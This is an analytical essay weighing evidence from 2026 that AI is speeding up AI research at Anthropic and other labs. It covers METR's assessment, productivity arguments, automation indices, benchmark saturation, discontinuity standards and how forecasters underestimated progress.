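This is a good objection. It fits the lower estimate for all developers, and METR doubts that AI caused most of the initial change. It fits less well with METR's guess about the present, but the evidence for that guess is mostly secret. More data should help settle this. If Anthropic had a single delayed gain, its scores should keep rising at the new steady rate. If AI is driving a feedback loop, Anthropic's scores should rise faster still, and OpenAI and Google should speed up again as they automate their own research.

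Some of the rise may also have been a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, apparently belonged to a new and larger class of model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives its estimate of the improvement in its title, and warns that the pace could fall back once computing power returns to its trend. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's later unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that, even allowing for the jump, the line afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before.

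An industry's revenue growth can accelerate even if no single company's does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth sped up because the faster-growing company came to make up a larger share of the revenue.

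### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that twice the progress means far more than twice the research. Her argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth in computation did not speed up, so efficiency must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.
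2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in discoveries. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts this at four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. By now the gain may have to be about tenfold.

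In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and coarse questions. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up of all the staff's work very unlikely.

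Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. At 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which is less than her argument requires. So if AI labour did cause the acceleration, a shortage of experiments cannot limit research as much as Whitfill and Wu's second model implied. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, so a lack of labour, rather than of computers, had been holding back at least some experiments.

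Under the same assumptions, doubling the rate of capability improvement again would be harder. For capability to improve at four times the old rate, efficiency would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast, and labour would have to rise 30- to 49-fold, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound like this, AI would have to multiply researchers' work about fivefold again, and keep doing so.

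### Code and delegated work

Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. People write more code per project when code is easier to produce, so eight times the code yields less than eight times the research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' output had at least doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

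Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that daily code per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The company's models did not start improving several times faster that summer, so lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring research. The company used its own models to rate how much of each piece of research and development work AI did. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. None of the work reached the highest level, full autonomy.

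If the work Claude led would have taken researchers 26% of their time, and Claude did it instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain would therefore have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Narayanan, who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, praised Anthropic for publishing the index but rejected the idea that it is a sign of an intelligence explosion. He argued that people were conflating several different things. A company can delegate tasks without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making progress faster. Progress can also get faster without recursive self-improvement, which can itself happen without an intelligence explosion.

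Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent for research. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. These teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained, and companies still need engineers. Many people had expected this level of automation to make software output explode and engineers obsolete. In research, Narayanan likewise expects AI to take over the tasks that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify.

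He also warns that researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures, and he thinks AI could make this worse. Productivity is visible immediately, before anyone can tell which discoveries mattered.

Narayanan wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. If METR is right, automation has already sped up progress at one company, at least on tasks with clear answers. The later steps are still unsettled. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic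 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which leaves little for Narayanan to respond to.

### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects a much more abrupt change. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps by 2027.

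He compares this with mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and some parts of AI research have progressed similarly. Tom's Hardware describes a test Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which the model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast the following April. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

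These are engineering results. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks they explain why so many researchers expect AI to surpass them. He agrees that AI will be superhuman at this kind of engineering within a few years, and that experiments will become far easier. But he doesn't think this will make the models different in nature, and he expects good ideas like the Transformer to become more valuable as execution gets easier.

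Real research tasks also seem to be much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Benchmark scores implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data did, and 41 times as long as Google's did.

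Part of this difference may come from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of the requests in a real workplace are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, no model can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis, along with the chance that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he studied. Still, a factor of 33 is large, and it supports METR's warning that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks.

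Patel accepts some of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He thinks it naive to expect today's systems to automate all office work, but his forecast depends on AI research being an exception.

Opinions differ less than these arguments suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

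### A change of pace or a jump?

None of these developments is a discontinuity by the standard AI Impacts applied to older technologies, which requires a substantial jump to be at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead. Mythos Preview is estimated to have brought eight months of progress in two months, which is a jump of half a year.

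The length of tasks that AI can complete has also been growing faster, without an obvious jump. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has since grown about tenfold a year. One year of growth at the new rate equals about 2.1 years at the old. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results.

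A faster pace can still take AI far ahead of the old trend without a sudden leap from one model to the next. If Anthropic's pace stayed at 1.9 times the old rate, it would take about eleven years to get ten years ahead. If the pace instead doubled every year, from about twice the old rate in the first year to four times in the second and eight times in the third, Anthropic would be about eleven years ahead after three years.

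Scores on an individual test can rise much faster than the Epoch Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score on the index rose only modestly over roughly the same period.

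Steady improvement can produce such a leap if a test's problems are of similar difficulty. In the table, a model's odds of solving a problem grow by a factor of about 2.1 every month.

| Month | Score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 12 | 99% |

The underlying ability improves as much from month −4 to month 0 as it does from month 4 to month 8, but the score rises by one percentage point in the first period and 63 in the second. A broad index avoids this distortion because it combines many tests of different difficulty, so when models are near the maximum score on one test, they are still in the middle of the range on another.

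Designers of a new test also choose problems that current models fail, so the top score tends to start near zero. Developers may then work on that test in particular. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than it scored with the standard setup.

The broad index also has weaknesses. Its points come from a statistical fit, so gaining twice as many points a year doesn't mean becoming useful twice as fast. It can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill by averaging it with other skills. And the tests it relies on are becoming too easy for the newest models. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research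 are also getting harder to measure. If models keep outgrowing the tests, the index could miss a real jump.

### Forecasters expected too little

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

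Specialists also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

This record is evidence that AI improves faster than most people expect, but not that it improves in jumps. Someone who expects the Epoch index to rise by seven points a year will be wrong every year if it steadily rises by 14. A small error in estimating a model's ability can also produce a huge error in predicting its FrontierMath score. If the true score was 94%, a model with one-thirtieth the odds of solving each problem would have scored about 34%, close to Todd's forecast. At the pace in the table above, AI improves by that much in four and a half months.

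The forecasts aren't independent of one another either. A single cause, such as the success of reasoning models, could have raised test scores, revenue and the use of AI in research. Eighteen months of errors in the same direction may therefore reflect only one or two surprises.

Gradualists can fairly say they predicted smooth progress rather than slow progress. But gradual progress is appealing partly because it lets people see what is coming and prepare. Over these 18 months, most forecasters expected too little progress even though the broad trends were visible.
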